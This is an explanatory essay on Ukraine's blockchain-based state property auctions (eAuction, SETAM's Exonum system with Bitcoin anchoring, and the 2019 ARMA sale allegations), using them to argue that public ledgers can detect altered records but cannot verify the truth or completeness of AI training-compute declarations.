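# Blockchain Government Auctions and Whether Public Ledgers Can Verify AI Training Compute

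## What a public ledger records and what a compute declaration states

In September 2017 Ukraine's justice ministry held its first trial auctions of seized property using a blockchain, a record kept in matching copies on several computers so that later changes can be detected. Deputy minister Serhiy Petukhov said the ministry wanted to end worries about manipulation of the sales (Reuters, *Ukrainian ministry carries out first blockchain transactions*, 2017). AI developers face a similar problem of trust when they report how much computing they used to train a model, because some governments attach legal duties to that number and outsiders usually cannot check it. Could a blockchain also verify these reports?

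A blockchain is one kind of public ledger, which is a record that people can inspect and add to, but in which nobody can change or remove an entry unnoticed. The technique is older than Bitcoin and does not depend on any currency. It combines a few simple parts, each of which provides a specific, limited guarantee.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint of data, a string of fixed length computed from a file of almost any size. SHA-256, the procedure that Bitcoin and many other systems use, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. A tiny change in the data gives an entirely different hash. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), an introduction from the US standards agency NIST, notes that the hash of "1" begins with 6b86b273 and the hash of "2" begins with d4735e3a. The same file always gives the same hash, so two people can confirm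 that they hold identical copies of a large file by comparing 64 characters.

This works only if a forger cannot find a different file with the same hash. Such pairs must exist, since there are more possible files than possible hashes, but finding any pair for SHA-256 would take about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts. Yaga and colleagues calculate that the whole Bitcoin network, at its 2015 speed, would have needed about 36 trillion years to find one. There is also no practical way to recover data from its hash, unless an outsider can guess the data. If a bid is a round sum of money, a rival can hash every plausible sum and look for a match, so designers often add a random number to the data before hashing.

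Hashes show only whether data changed. Digital signatures also show which key was used to sign it. The signer holds a secret number, the private key, and publishes a related number, the public key. Software computes a signature from the private key and the message, and anybody with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that key and to exactly that message. If somebody alters one digit of the message, the check fails. As Yaga and colleagues point out, a blockchain by itself cannot connect keys to real-world identities, so an auction house or a regulator has to keep its own register of which key belongs to whom.

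### One bid among eight

A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one. Suppose that an auction receives eight bids. The software hashes each bid, which gives h1 to h8. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, joins the results in pairs and hashes again, until a single top hash remains:

```
                      top hash
                /                  \
           h1234                    h5678
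          /     \                  /     \
       h12       h34            h56       h78
      /   \     /   \          /   \     /   \
     h1   h2   h3   h4        h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The organiser publishes the top hash. The third bidder later wants to check that her bid is in the record. She computes h3 from her own bid, and the organiser sends her h4, h12 and h5678. She combines h3 with h4 to get h34, then h12 with h34 to get h1234, then h1234 with h5678. If the result equals the published top hash, her bid is in the tree, and she has checked this without seeing any other bid.

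Suppose somebody changes her bid from 120,000 to 90,000 hryvnias after the auction. This changes h3, and with it h34, h1234 and the top hash, which no longer matches the published one. To hide the change, the forger would have to find other data that produce the old hashes, and that search would take trillions of years.

The method scales well because each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries and adds only one hash to the proof. A tree with eight entries, or 2<sup>3</sup>, needs three hashes per proof. Twenty levels hold 2<sup>20</sup> entries, or 1,048,576, so a proof for one bid in a million needs about twenty hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The number of entries need not be a power of two. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies public logs for the certificates that identify websites. It includes an example tree with seven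 entries, where most proofs take three hashes and the proof for the last entry takes two. The design also marks single entries and pairs differently before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

Some systems also fix the length of the list. In *Merkelized List*, part of the documentation for Exonum, a software package for building blockchains, the final hash covers both the top of the tree and the number of entries. A verifier can then confirm that the list has exactly eight entries, but not whether the auction site turned away a ninth bid.

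### Who keeps the record

The bidder's check works only if she has the original top hash. If the organiser can also replace the published hash unnoticed, the tree gives no protection. Blockchains address this by linking batches of entries together and distributing copies.

The software groups entries into blocks. Each block has a header, which typically contains a hash covering the block's entries, a timestamp and the hash of the previous block's header. Changing an old entry changes the hash of its block, which then no longer matches the value in the next block. A forger could hide the change by recomputing all the later blocks, but would also have to get everybody else to accept the new version. The record-keepers therefore need a rule for agreeing on each new block and for choosing between rival versions. This agreement is usually called consensus.

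Anyone can become a record-keeper on an open blockchain such as Bitcoin. Bitcoin makes participation costly so that nobody can take over by inventing thousands of fake participants. Record-keepers compete to find a number that, hashed together with the block's header, gives a result below a set target, and the winner publishes the next block. Yaga and colleagues tried an easy version of this puzzle that required a hash starting with six zeros. Finding the answer took 10,730,896 guesses and 54 seconds on fairly old hardware, and checking it took one hash. When two versions of the chain compete, participants adopt the one with the most work behind it, so a forger would have to outpace all the other record-keepers combined to rewrite old entries.

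In a permissioned blockchain, the owner or a consortium of organisations selects the record-keepers in advance. Since the record-keepers know one another, they can take turns or vote on blocks, which is much faster and uses little electricity. However, outsiders depend on the people in charge. Yaga and colleagues warn that the owner or consortium can replace any number of blocks, and that administrators may be able to shut out particular users. If a ministry runs such a chain with a few partners, its record is harder to change than an ordinary database because several parties have to cooperate. How much harder depends on how independent the partners are.

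Open chains can also be changed. In 2016 an attacker exploited a faulty program on the Ethereum blockchain and took about $50 million worth of its currency. Most users agreed to move to a new version of the chain that returned the money, while a minority kept using the old one. Everyone could see the change. Yaga and colleagues therefore prefer the terms "tamper evident" and "tamper resistant" to the more common "immutable".

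Anchoring gives a permissioned blockchain some of the protection of an open one. Exonum's *Anchoring Service* describes software that takes the hash of the latest block on the permissioned chain at regular intervals, typically between ten minutes and an hour. A group of record-keepers signs a Bitcoin transaction containing this hash; for a group of ten, the documentation recommends requiring seven signatures. Once the transaction is in the Bitcoin blockchain, anyone with access to the permissioned chain can recompute the hash and compare the two. If the record-keepers later conspire to rewrite the anchored blocks, the hashes will differ.

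The documentation overstates the protection when it says that nobody can falsify the history even if the record-keepers collude, because they can still rewrite their own copies. Anchoring lets others detect a rewrite only if someone outside the group can read the chain and compares it with the anchored record. It does not protect blocks that the service has not yet anchored. Collusion is a practical danger for any chain with few record-keepers. Exonum's notes to its anchoring software describe both rewriting and equivocation (showing different people different versions of the record) as real threats in private blockchains.

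### Training runs and FLOP

Current AI models contain a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine the model's output for a given input. A training run is the process that sets these weights. Computers feed batches of text, images or other data through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired output, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this many times. The largest runs use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

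Developers and regulators measure computing in FLOP. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026) defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, the form in which computers usually handle decimals. FLOP in this sense is a total number of operations, while FLOP/s is the number performed per second. The largest training runs probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, which summarises an international scientific assessment. A single chip that sustained 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to perform that many, and 20,000 such chips would need about 58 days.

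Governments tie legal duties to training compute mainly because developers can estimate it when they plan a large run, whereas a model's abilities can't be tested until the model exists. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable, and very large runs are so expensive that a high threshold affects only a few companies. Compute is also a single number that a law can refer to. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. But compute is a rough substitute for what regulators care about, since better methods let developers reach the same ability with less of it.

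A compute declaration is a developer's or data centre's own statement of how much computing it used, and for what. It might give the name of a model, the dates of the run, the number and type of chips, and a total in FLOP. A developer can sign such a statement and put it, or its hash, on a public ledger.

### Altered, untrue or missing

Three questions about a record are easy to run together:

- Did anybody alter the record after its author wrote it?
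- Was the entry true at the time of writing?
- Is anything missing?

Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train a model but declares 8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, just below the European threshold. The developer signs the declaration, the record-keepers add it to a permissioned blockchain, and an hour later the chain's latest hash is recorded in Bitcoin. Every check described so far will succeed. The signature is valid, the Merkle proof leads to the right top hash, and the anchor matches. Five years later, an auditor can establish that the declaration is exactly the one the developer submitted, but the declared figure will still be false.

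A ledger is designed to guard against alteration, which is useful because a developer that has published a signed figure cannot quietly revise it after an accident or once an investigation starts. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues compare registration to notarization in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, an internet standard for registering signed statements about products. They note that registration does not stop dishonest issuers but does make them accountable. If a leaked document later shows the true total, the signed declaration is evidence against the developer, but someone has to find that document first.

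A ledger can also show that data existed by a certain date. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof for Transparency Services* (Fassbender, 2026), a draft proposal from a company that offers such a service, describes an AI laboratory that anchors the hash of a signed statement about its model weights. A regulator could then confirm that the weights existed by the time of a certain Bitcoin block. The draft states that this does not prove who made the weights, how good they are or whether they comply with any rule.

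A blockchain can store a sensor reading or a typed figure, but it may have no way to check whether that entry matches events outside the ledger. Computer scientists call this the oracle problem. *Trusting records* (Lemieux, 2016) similarly concluded that blockchain technology could help keep the information in a proposed land registry intact but could not guarantee that it had been reliable to begin with.

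An online bid is itself a digital message, and sending it is the event that the ledger records. The bidder may be a front for somebody else, but the entry is unlikely to differ from the message. A training run, however, takes place in a data centre, and a compute declaration only describes it. To check the declared figure of 8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, a verifier needs evidence about the chips, the electricity or the computation itself. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists the verification of computing workloads as an unsolved technical problem.

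Missing entries are even harder to check, because there is nothing to inspect. A developer could declare one run truthfully and leave out a second run in another building. A Merkle proof shows that an entry is present, and a fixed list length rules out extra entries on that list, but neither can reveal a run that nobody submitted. In nuclear inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether a state's declaration of its nuclear material is correct and, separately, whether it is complete. The declaration can only be a starting point for checking completeness, because inspectors are looking for material that is not in it.

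## How Ukraine's blockchain auctions worked

Ukraine had a blockchain auction project before the justice ministry's auctions of September 2017. The system, called eAuction or Auction 3.0, opened for public testing on 22 February 2016, according to ForkLog's *The World's First State Auction on the Blockchain Being Tested in Ukraine* (2016). The Innovation and Development Foundation, a non-governmental organisation led by Georgian reformers, ran the project. Distributed Lab, a Ukrainian software group, built the system with help from Microsoft and two large banks. Project leader Lasha Antadze said the aim was to reduce corruption and mismanagement in the sale and lease of state property.

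### The 2016 trials

Several private trading platforms took bids in eAuction. Each platform ran a node, a computer that keeps the records. A bidder who trusted none of the platforms could set up her own node.

When a bidder paid, the bank produced a signed receipt, which went onto the blockchain and showed that the money had passed through a particular platform. The more money a platform had handled, the more its vote counted. Pavel Kravchenko, one of the developers, told IBTimes that users would abandon a platform that turned away high bids to favour somebody else, and that the platform would then lose its influence over the record. The weighting was an attempt to deal with rejected bids, which leave no entry on the blockchain. It depended on bidders noticing the rejection and on no single platform handling most of the money.

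The first public auction took place in Kherson region on 7 July 2016, and the city of Bila Tserkva followed on 5 August by leasing out unused municipal premises. ForkLog's *One More Ukrainian City Starts Using Blockchain Platform Auction 3.0* (2016) reports that the mayor then ordered the city to use the system for its other leases. The trials covered only leases because Ukrainian law did not yet allow public property to be sold this way. Odesa played a smaller part. Its governor, the former Georgian president Mikheil Saakashvili, signed a memorandum in March on introducing the system nationwide, and in July the organisers of a blockchain conference in the city used eAuction to sell their last ticket. Five trading platforms took part in that sale, according to ForkLog.

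### Bitfury and SETAM

The justice ministry chose a different supplier, Bitfury, which mined bitcoin and sold blockchain software. Bitfury signed a memorandum with Ukraine's e-government agency on 13 April 2017 and a second agreement, with the justice ministry, on 8 June. ForkLog's *BitFury Signs a Memorandum on Cooperation with Ukraine's Ministry of Justice* (2017) says the second agreement covered the ministry's basic registers and SETAM, the state enterprise that auctions seized property.

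SETAM already ran ordinary online auctions and had sold some 18,000 lots. In late June, its head, Viktor Vyshnov, told a press conference that the blockchain project would include a public audit module that would let any participant check that the system had accepted their price (Interfax-Ukraine, *SETAM starts selling Ukreximbank's property*, 2017). The ministry held its trial auctions on 6 September. Deputy minister Petukhov wanted the information to be "accessible to everyone" (quoted in Aris, *The blockchain of public record*, 2017). SETAM announced its new trading name, OpenMarket, on the day of its first blockchain auctions.

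Local authorities in Kherson region and Bila Tserkva trialled blockchain auctions on eAuction in 2016, more than a year before SETAM's began. eAuction's promoters had also put up billboards in Kyiv advertising the world's first blockchain auction. These trials contradict Vyshnov's claim, in an interview for Cryptonews' *Blockchain in Action*, that SETAM's were the first electronic auctions in the world to use a blockchain. Ukrinform's *Ukraine among world leaders in blockchain innovation* reports that the justice ministry repeated the claim. SETAM may still have been the first state body to sell property through a blockchain auction as part of its regular business, because the earlier public auctions were trials and covered only leases.

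### From seizure to listing

Before a debtor's seized property is auctioned, an enforcement officer inventories it. *Правозастосовчі аспекти адміністративної процедури державної реєстрації речових прав на нерухоме майно* (Leheza and Kruhovyi, 2019), a Ukrainian law article, describes the procedure for real estate. If a court has ruled against a debtor who owns a flat, the officer visits the flat and records its floor area, the number and purpose of its rooms, the material of the walls, and any outbuildings. If the debtor refuses entry, the officer needs a court decision and at least two witnesses to go in. The witnesses are there partly to stop the officer from deliberately leaving property out of the inventory.

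A licensed appraiser then values the flat, because the law forbids the officer to set the price. For mortgaged property, a court sets it. The valuation is valid for six months. Ukraine's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that selling at a price from an expired valuation breaks the auction rules, but Leheza and Kruhovyi note that valuations often expire during the sale.

The officer sends the documents to SETAM, which creates the listing from them. SETAM can add photographs and description but takes the rest from the officer's papers. The software then sets the date of the auction according to the starting price:

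- 10 calendar days of preparation for lots up to 5,000 hryvnias
- 20 days for lots up to 1 million hryvnias
- 30 days for anything more expensive.

SETAM's staff check each application before listing it and return it to the officer if they find mistakes, according to the Council of Europe's *Judicial E-Auctions in Ukraine* (2023), a presentation by a private enforcement officer from Kyiv. If the inventory leaves out a garage and nobody notices during this document check, the blockchain will preserve a listing without the garage.

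### From bid to blockchain

Bidders register on the site and pay a deposit through a bank, so the auctions also depend on banks' systems. When a cyberattack disrupted Ukrainian banks on 27 June 2017, SETAM's own computers kept working, but it had to postpone auctions because bidders could not pay their deposits.

During the auction, the system recorded bids on a permissioned blockchain built with Exonum, Bitfury's software. Each participant received a hash, which she could use to look up her bid on the auction website and check the details. Exonum's *Rebuilding citizen trust in government e-auctions* says that the blockchain stored all data about each auction. It also calls the hash a digital signature, but the two are different. Anybody can compute a hash of a bid that was never sent, so a bidder would need a signature from SETAM or the nodes to prove to a court that the system had accepted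 her bid. The description doesn't make clear whether bidders received a signature as well.

Four servers held copies of the record. Systems of this type normally require just over two thirds of the servers to agree before anything is added, which here would be three of the four. Exonum described a stricter rule under which every server had to agree, but then one broken server could have stopped all the auctions. The three-server rule fits Vyshnov's statement that the auctions could continue through an attack or a partial equipment failure. It would also allow the operators of any three servers, acting together, to add whatever they liked.

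Exonum's and Vyshnov's accounts make it possible to say roughly where the record began and ended:

| Step | Who acts | Entry on the blockchain |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure and inventory | Enforcement officer | None described |
| Valuation | Licensed appraiser | None described; the resulting price appears in the listing |
| Listing | SETAM, from the officer's documents | Probably, as part of the auction data |
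| Admission of bidders | SETAM and the bidders' banks | Unclear; none described for people turned away |
| Bids | Bidders | Yes, with a hash for each participant |
| Result | Auction software | Probably, as part of the auction data |
| Payment and transfer of ownership | Winner, bank and officials | None described |

The blockchain covered the bidding and the software's selection of a winner. For earlier decisions, it contained only the results, which someone had typed in as text or numbers.

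### Anchoring to Bitcoin

Four servers give limited protection if their operators collude. Exonum's developer notes explain that rewriting Bitcoin is expensive, while the operators of a private chain face no such cost. Outsiders who rely on a private chain, such as the bidders, debtors and creditors at SETAM, therefore need some other way to hold its operators to account.

Bitfury had already proposed a remedy in its November 2016 white paper, *On Blockchain Auditability*. According to CoinDesk's *Bitfury Paper Makes Case For Auditability As Blockchain's Defining Feature*, the white paper compared a public blockchain to a newspaper. If an organisation prints a fingerprint of its records in a popular newspaper, it cannot show different readers different values. To change the fingerprint later, it would have to reprint every copy and destroy the old ones. Anchoring publishes the fingerprint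 on the Bitcoin blockchain instead.

According to Exonum's documentation, the operators choose an interval, counted in blocks. If it is 1,000, the software anchors blocks 1,000, 2,000 and so on. For each one, it prepares a small Bitcoin transaction containing the block's number and 32-byte hash. The nodes sign the transaction, and with four nodes, three signatures are enough. The transaction also returns the unspent bitcoins to the nodes' shared address, and the next anchoring transaction spends them, so the anchors form a chain inside Bitcoin. Since nobody can spend the same bitcoins twice, the operators cannot continue this chain in two conflicting versions.

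To check a bid in block 1,640, an auditor needs a copy of the Exonum chain up to block 2,000. She recomputes the hashes from block 1,640 onwards and compares the final hash with the one in the Bitcoin transaction for block 2,000. If they match, nobody has changed the bid since that transaction entered Bitcoin. Exonum published a small program that runs this check for a given block.

Ordinary bidders had an easier but weaker check: they could look up their hash on the auction website, but they had to trust that the site showed the real record. A bidder who suspected manipulation could ask the East Europe Foundation, a Ukrainian non-profit that served as the outside auditor, to investigate. Vyshnov said that the foundation monitored the process and that other auditors could also verify the system. Neither he nor Exonum explains whether the foundation kept its own copy of the chain. If it relied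 on SETAM for the data, it could check only what SETAM provided.

### The time between anchors

Anchoring does not protect new blocks until the next anchor. Suppose the software anchors once an hour, at 10:00 and 11:00, and an auction ends at 10:20. Anna wins with a bid of 120,000 hryvnias, and Bohdan comes second with 115,000. At 10:30 the operators of all four servers agree to help Bohdan. They replace the blocks written since 10:00 with new ones in which Anna's highest bid was 110,000. At 11:00 the software anchors the new version, and from then on Bitcoin protects the false record. An auditor who compares the chain with Bitcoin the next day will find that they match.

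Anna would still have some evidence. Her hash no longer matches the record, and other people may have watched the auction live or saved a copy of the page. If one of the four operators refuses to take part, its server keeps the original blocks. But the anchor does not help her, because it came too late.

A shorter interval leaves less time for such a rewrite. Exonum's documentation suggests an hour at most, but according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Enterprise Blockchain on … Bitcoin?*, Bitfury advised business customers to anchor at least once a day. Exonum counted 4,000 auctions at SETAM in the first five months, or about 27 a day. With daily anchoring, the operators could have rewritten a whole day's auctions shortly before each anchor. Cost is a reason to anchor less often. Bitfury charged $10 per anchor on its later, hosted version of Exonum, or $3,650 a year for daily anchoring and $87,600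 for hourly anchoring.

Vyshnov and Exonum say that SETAM copied its data to Bitcoin regularly, but they don't say how often. Exonum lists the interval among the settings that operators can change on a running chain. In Ukrinform's *Assets worth almost UAH 700 mln sold at blockchain-based auctions*, Vyshnov says that "saved information cannot be removed or forged". This claim is therefore too strong, at least for data that the software had not yet copied to Bitcoin.

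### Who ran the servers, and for how long

Vyshnov called the four servers independent, but neither he nor Exonum's account named their operators. This is a serious gap because the protection the servers offered depended on who ran them. If SETAM, Bitfury, the auditor and a bank had each run one, at least three organisations with different interests would have had to cooperate to rewrite the data. If SETAM had run all four, perhaps in different buildings, the servers would have protected the data against fire and broken disks, but SETAM could still have rewritten it. The earlier eAuction had handled this more openly by letting anybody set up a node.

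It is also unclear whether the system has stopped and, if so, when. Vyshnov described it as still running after its first year, by which time SETAM had also begun to auction land leases. Later accounts of OpenMarket omit the blockchain. The 2023 presentation from Kyiv lists the main events in SETAM's history, including the 2017 name change, but does not mention a blockchain. Neither does SETAM's *Investment Digest #4* (2026), a notice of new auctions from May 2026. The auctions have clearly continued, and the blockchain may have too, or SETAM may have switched it off without announcing it.

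Exonum has had little maintenance in recent years. Its anchoring package was first released in July 2017 and last released on 1 April 2020. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, found no changes to the anchoring code in the year before its latest check and dates the last change to the main Exonum code to 25 February 2024. Software can keep running without updates, but security faults found after the last one remain unless the operators fix them themselves.

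Every anchor costs a Bitcoin fee, and the administrators must add bitcoins to the shared address when its balance runs low, or the anchoring will eventually stop. Bitcoin should still contain the dates of SETAM's first and latest anchors, and anyone who knew the right address could look them up. Exonum's anchors all contain the letters "EXONUM", so someone with enough time could list them all. But the letters do not identify the customer, and neither Exonum nor Vyshnov gives SETAM's address in describing the system.

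## What happened at the auctions after the blockchain was added

Exonum, SETAM's supplier, reported 4,000 successful auctions and $24.5 million in sales in the first five months, and said the number of bidders and the average price of a lot had gone up. Viktor Vyshnov, SETAM's head, told Cryptonews that the first year brought 12,338 successful auctions worth more than 2.5 billion hryvnias, or about $89 million. He said prices had grown by an average of 12% before the blockchain was added and 18% after, and that greater trust had helped attract bidders, banks and local authorities. In October 2018 SETAM began to auction leases on public land. It leased nine of the first ten plots, with yearly payments up by an average of 34.3%.

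Ukrinform published a total that looks very different, quoting Vyshnov as saying that SETAM had held 24,202 blockchain auctions since September 2017 and that only 447 had succeeded, raising 692 million hryvnias. At the exchange rate in the Cryptonews interview, Exonum's $24.5 million is about 688 million hryvnias, so the two statements probably cover the same months, and 447 is probably a misprint for a number above 4,000. Even with that correction, only about one auction in six would have ended in a sale.

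### Did the blockchain raise prices?

The rise from 12% to 18% may be accurate, but the blockchain did not necessarily cause it. Testing that would require comparing the blockchain auctions with similar lots that SETAM sold without a blockchain in the same months. Neither Exonum nor Vyshnov offers such a comparison, and several other things changed at about the same time. SETAM took a new trading name on the day of its first blockchain auctions. In June 2018 the justice ministry opened the system to private trading platforms, according to Open Government Partnership's *Open Standard for e-System (UA0071)*, a review of Ukraine's promises to an international programme for government transparency. New platforms can bring in new bidders with or without a blockchain.

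More bidders tend to mean higher prices. Myrna (2023), in *Competition in online land lease auctions in Ukraine*, analysed an online pilot for leasing public farmland that began in October 2018, apparently the one SETAM took part in. Plots with more bidders and more active bidding were more likely to be leased, and at higher rents. Vyshnov may be right that the blockchain attracted some of SETAM's extra bidders, but his figures don't distinguish them from people who came through a new partner or wanted what was on sale that year.

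The measure is also a problem. Vyshnov does not define price growth, but he presumably means the rise from the starting price to the winning bid, which depends on the valuation as well as the bidding. If a flat worth 1 million hryvnias sells for 1.05 million, price growth is 5% when the appraiser values it correctly, but 50% when the appraiser values it at 700,000. A run of low valuations would therefore make the auctions look more competitive than they were.

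Over a longer period the gain is hard to see. The presentation for the Council of Europe by a Kyiv enforcement officer lists 522,114 auctions from 2014 to 2023, of which 15.7% succeeded, with an average price increase of 11.4%. This is lower than even Vyshnov's figure from before the blockchain. If both figures were calculated the same way, the improvement did not last, but the methods may have differed, and the full-scale war from 2022 must have affected the later sales.

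Most auctions probably failed for lack of bidders. The same totals show that bidders took part 385,625 times, less than once per auction, so a large share of lots attracted nobody. SETAM's staff relist unsold property at a lower price, so one unpopular lot can account for several failed auctions. A better record of bids does little to help sell a lot that nobody bids on. According to Komersant Ukrainian's *The Ministry of Justice's e-auctions are breaking records*, the justice ministry attributed OpenMarket's growth in 2025 mainly to competition among buyers, with 3.41 participants per successful auction.

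### The sales of seized goods in 2019

The most serious allegations about SETAM concern property it sold for the Asset Recovery and Management Agency (ARMA), which manages assets seized in criminal cases. In February 2019 the justice ministry placed SETAM under ARMA's management. Transparency International Ukraine's *The system of electronic trade in seized property*, published in summer 2019, reports that ARMA had earned almost 145 million hryvnias from sales so far that year, 47 times its figure for 2018.

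On 12 July 2022 NABU, Ukraine's National Anti-Corruption Bureau, and the specialised anti-corruption prosecutors named ARMA's former head and four other people as suspects. They allege that ARMA obtained the property on the pretext of carrying out a judge's orders, and that its officials then justified selling it by issuing findings that the goods were difficult to store or would soon lose value. They also allege that a company involved in the scheme valued the goods far too low, that SETAM used that value in its online auction, and that the participants arranged the bidding so that a company they had already chosen would win.

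The investigators describe four groups of sales, all in 2019:

| Property | Alleged sale price compared with market value |
|---|---|
| Three plots of land in Odesa region, bought earlier for Auchan shopping centres | One eighteenth |
| 2,600 tonnes of river sand in Kyiv region | One sixth |
| More than 4,500 tonnes of urea, a fertiliser | Just over one fifth |
| Grain, groats and oil crops | One quarter |

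In December 2022 the investigators added more suspects, including Vyshnov, SETAM's general director from May 2016 to February 2020, who had said that nobody could forge the auction data. NABU's *Seized assets fraud* alleges that his role was to ensure that discounted goods went to companies chosen in advance. The director of a private company allegedly supplied other bidders controlled by the group to make the auctions look competitive. The alleged organiser was Andrii Dovbenko, a lawyer who, according to NABU, had indirectly influenced policy at the justice ministry, ARMA and SETAM for years.

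The loss was estimated at more than 426 million hryvnias in July 2022, and further examination had raised the estimate to 485 million by December. When NABU and the prosecutors sent the case to court on 1 May 2025, Transparency International Ukraine's *Case Against Former ARMA Head Yanchuk Sent to Court* gave the loss as more than 440 million, without explaining the lower figure. News reports in 2026 still used 485 million. All these amounts depend on an estimate of what the goods would have fetched in an honest sale.

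The eleven defendants are now the former heads of ARMA and SETAM, another ARMA official, a SETAM specialist, two appraisers, a company director and four lawyers. Transparency International Ukraine's *Dovbenko Case on Alleged Abuses at ARMA* reports that the court scheduled the first preparatory hearing for 23 May 2025. A later hearing could not go ahead in full because one appraiser was away on military service. NABU placed Dovbenko on its wanted list in April 2023. He has told the court that he lives and works in Britain, and he takes part by video.

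The case was still at the preparatory stage in August 2026, according to *Андрій Довбенко*, a 23 September article by the Ukrainian news site Telegraf (2026). On 18 August the High Anti-Corruption Court refused defence requests to return the indictment to the prosecutor, and the defence cannot appeal that decision. No court has convicted any of the eleven defendants, who are presumed innocent under Ukraine's constitution.

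### A rigged sale with an accurate record

It is unclear whether the blockchain recorded these sales. Transparency International Ukraine's *Embezzlement of ARMA property* places them between February and July 2019, and that April a SETAM representative told the Open Government Partnership reviewers that its platform used blockchain technology. But in describing the case, neither NABU nor Transparency International Ukraine says whether ARMA's lots went through it.

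The answer would make little difference to the alleged scheme, because it didn't require anyone to alter a record. In a hypothetical sale, an appraiser values a cargo of fertiliser worth 50 million hryvnias at 10 million, and SETAM lists it at that price. Two companies controlled by the same person register and pay their deposits. One bids 10 million, and the other wins with 10.1 million. The blockchain stores both bids exactly as the companies sent them, each company receives a hash that matches its bid, and the software correctly picks the higher one. An auditor who compares the chain with its anchor in Bitcoin finds nothing wrong, although the state has lost almost 40 million hryvnias.

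The valuation in this example was false before anyone recorded it, as an invented FLOP total in a compute declaration would be. The two companies' bids are genuine and mislead only because outsiders assume the companies are competing. To discover that they aren't, an investigator needs evidence from outside the blockchain, such as records of company ownership, bank transfers or phone calls.

A reliable record could still help with such an investigation. If the same two companies repeatedly bid against each other and always stopped just above the starting price, the stored bids would show the pattern, and nobody could secretly alter them later. Investigators would also need to know who the bidders were and what the goods were worth.

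Bidders can also misuse the auction rules openly. The enforcement officer's presentation for the Council of Europe describes a trick called a carousel, which exploits a rule that passes the lot to the next-highest bidder if the winner fails to pay. Suppose a car starts at 100,000 hryvnias. One member of a group of three bids the starting price, and the other two push the bidding up to 900,000. An honest buyer who would have paid 400,000 sees no point in bidding. The two high bidders then don't pay, and the car goes to their partner for 100,000. A blockchain would record these bids accurately but wouldn't prevent the trick. SETAM counters it with a rule that lets anyone place a special bid at any level, even below the current highest offer. The honest buyer can then bid 400,000 and be next in line when the other two drop out.

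### One body in charge of the sale and the rules

Transparency International Ukraine, an anti-corruption organisation, criticised SETAM in 2019, three years before NABU named any suspects. It had an interest in the matter because it had helped create Prozorro.Sale, the state auction system that SETAM competed with. But most of its criticisms were about things anyone could check on SETAM's website.

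Its main objection was that SETAM both organised auctions and administered the central system, so it supervised itself. SETAM competed with the other platforms that brought bidders to the system, while controlling the database they all used. A bidder with a complaint about SETAM's auctions had to take it to SETAM. An administrator can normally disconnect a platform for serious violations, but SETAM had no reason to disconnect itself. After the ministry moved SETAM under ARMA, the agency that wanted to sell the goods also managed the company that auctioned them.

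The article by Transparency International Ukraine also found that SETAM's website could show that somebody had offered to take part and been rejected, but not who decided, when or why. SETAM had no system for recording disqualifications. It did not publish information about participants or the final contracts, so outsiders could not tell whether a sale had gone through, or on what terms. Sellers could also discourage competition by describing an item so dully or incompletely that only an insider would recognise it as a bargain, and buyers could not ask questions on the site.

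The missing record of disqualifications is the worst of these gaps, because the blockchain was meant to rebuild trust. Excluding a rival helps a favoured buyer at least as much as altering a bid does, yet a bidder whom SETAM turned away had no hash and so nothing to check. SETAM could have recorded every application and refusal on the same chain, with the reason for each refusal and the name of the official responsible. Rejected bidders would then have had something to challenge, though the refusals could still have been unfair.

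In 2019 the blockchain also became an obstacle to SETAM's competitors. A ministry decree of 12 February separated running the database from organising the auctions, and the ministry then held a tender for an organiser, which SETAM won in March. The Open Government Partnership reviewers call the tender competitive in form only. Candidates needed a trading system built on a particular blockchain-based technology, which ruled out Prozorro.Sale and other systems built differently. They also needed branches in two thirds of Ukraine's regions, the means to store and transport goods, and at least 5 million hryvnias in share capital. The reviewers considered the branches unnecessary for online sales and thought an organiser could hire another company for storage.

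In its allegations, NABU also mentions a competition, won by SETAM, to select a trading platform, but does not identify it as this tender. Whatever its motive, the ministry required a specific technology. It could instead have required that outsiders be able to detect a changed bid, which another system might have made possible by publishing signed records or hashes.

The conflict of interest continued after the tender. In August 2020 a new order gave the database to Prozorro.Sale and left the auctions with SETAM, but officials had not finished connecting the two systems by the end of that year's review. In 2023 SETAM was still the only organiser of these auctions and was also one of the 12 operators connected to its platform.

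### Prozorro.Sale and the land leases

Prozorro.Sale, launched in 2016, addressed the same problem of trust by publishing the data from an ordinary central database and having private platforms compete to bring in bidders. Open Contracting Partnership (2019), which promotes open data in public contracts, quotes the reform's guiding principle as "everybody sees everything". The database's operator could in theory change an old entry, but anyone who had downloaded the earlier data could expose the change. Published hashes are meant to reduce this reliance on somebody having kept a copy.

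The best evidence on the system's effects comes from leases of public farmland. A 2021 reform transferred the leasing of this land from a central agency to local governments and required them to use online auctions. Transparency International Ukraine says that earlier land auctions took place offline and on SETAM's platform. Rent averaged more than $400 per hectare at Prozorro.Sale's auctions between November 2021 and March 2022, compared with $157 before.

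*Impacts of Transparent Online Auctions on Public Land Lease Revenue* (Deininger, Ali and Neyter 2022), a World Bank working paper, used the reform to estimate the effect of the new auctions and found that lease revenue doubled almost at once. The journal version, *Impacts of a mandatory shift to decentralized online auctions on revenue* (Deininger, Ali and Neyter 2023), puts the increase at 175% in its preferred analysis, which brought revenue to 2.75 times its earlier level. It also calculates that local governments would have earned an extra $500 million a year if all the public land transferred since 2015 had been auctioned this way. That figure is less certain than the estimated increase, since rents would probably have been lower if so much more land had come up for auction.

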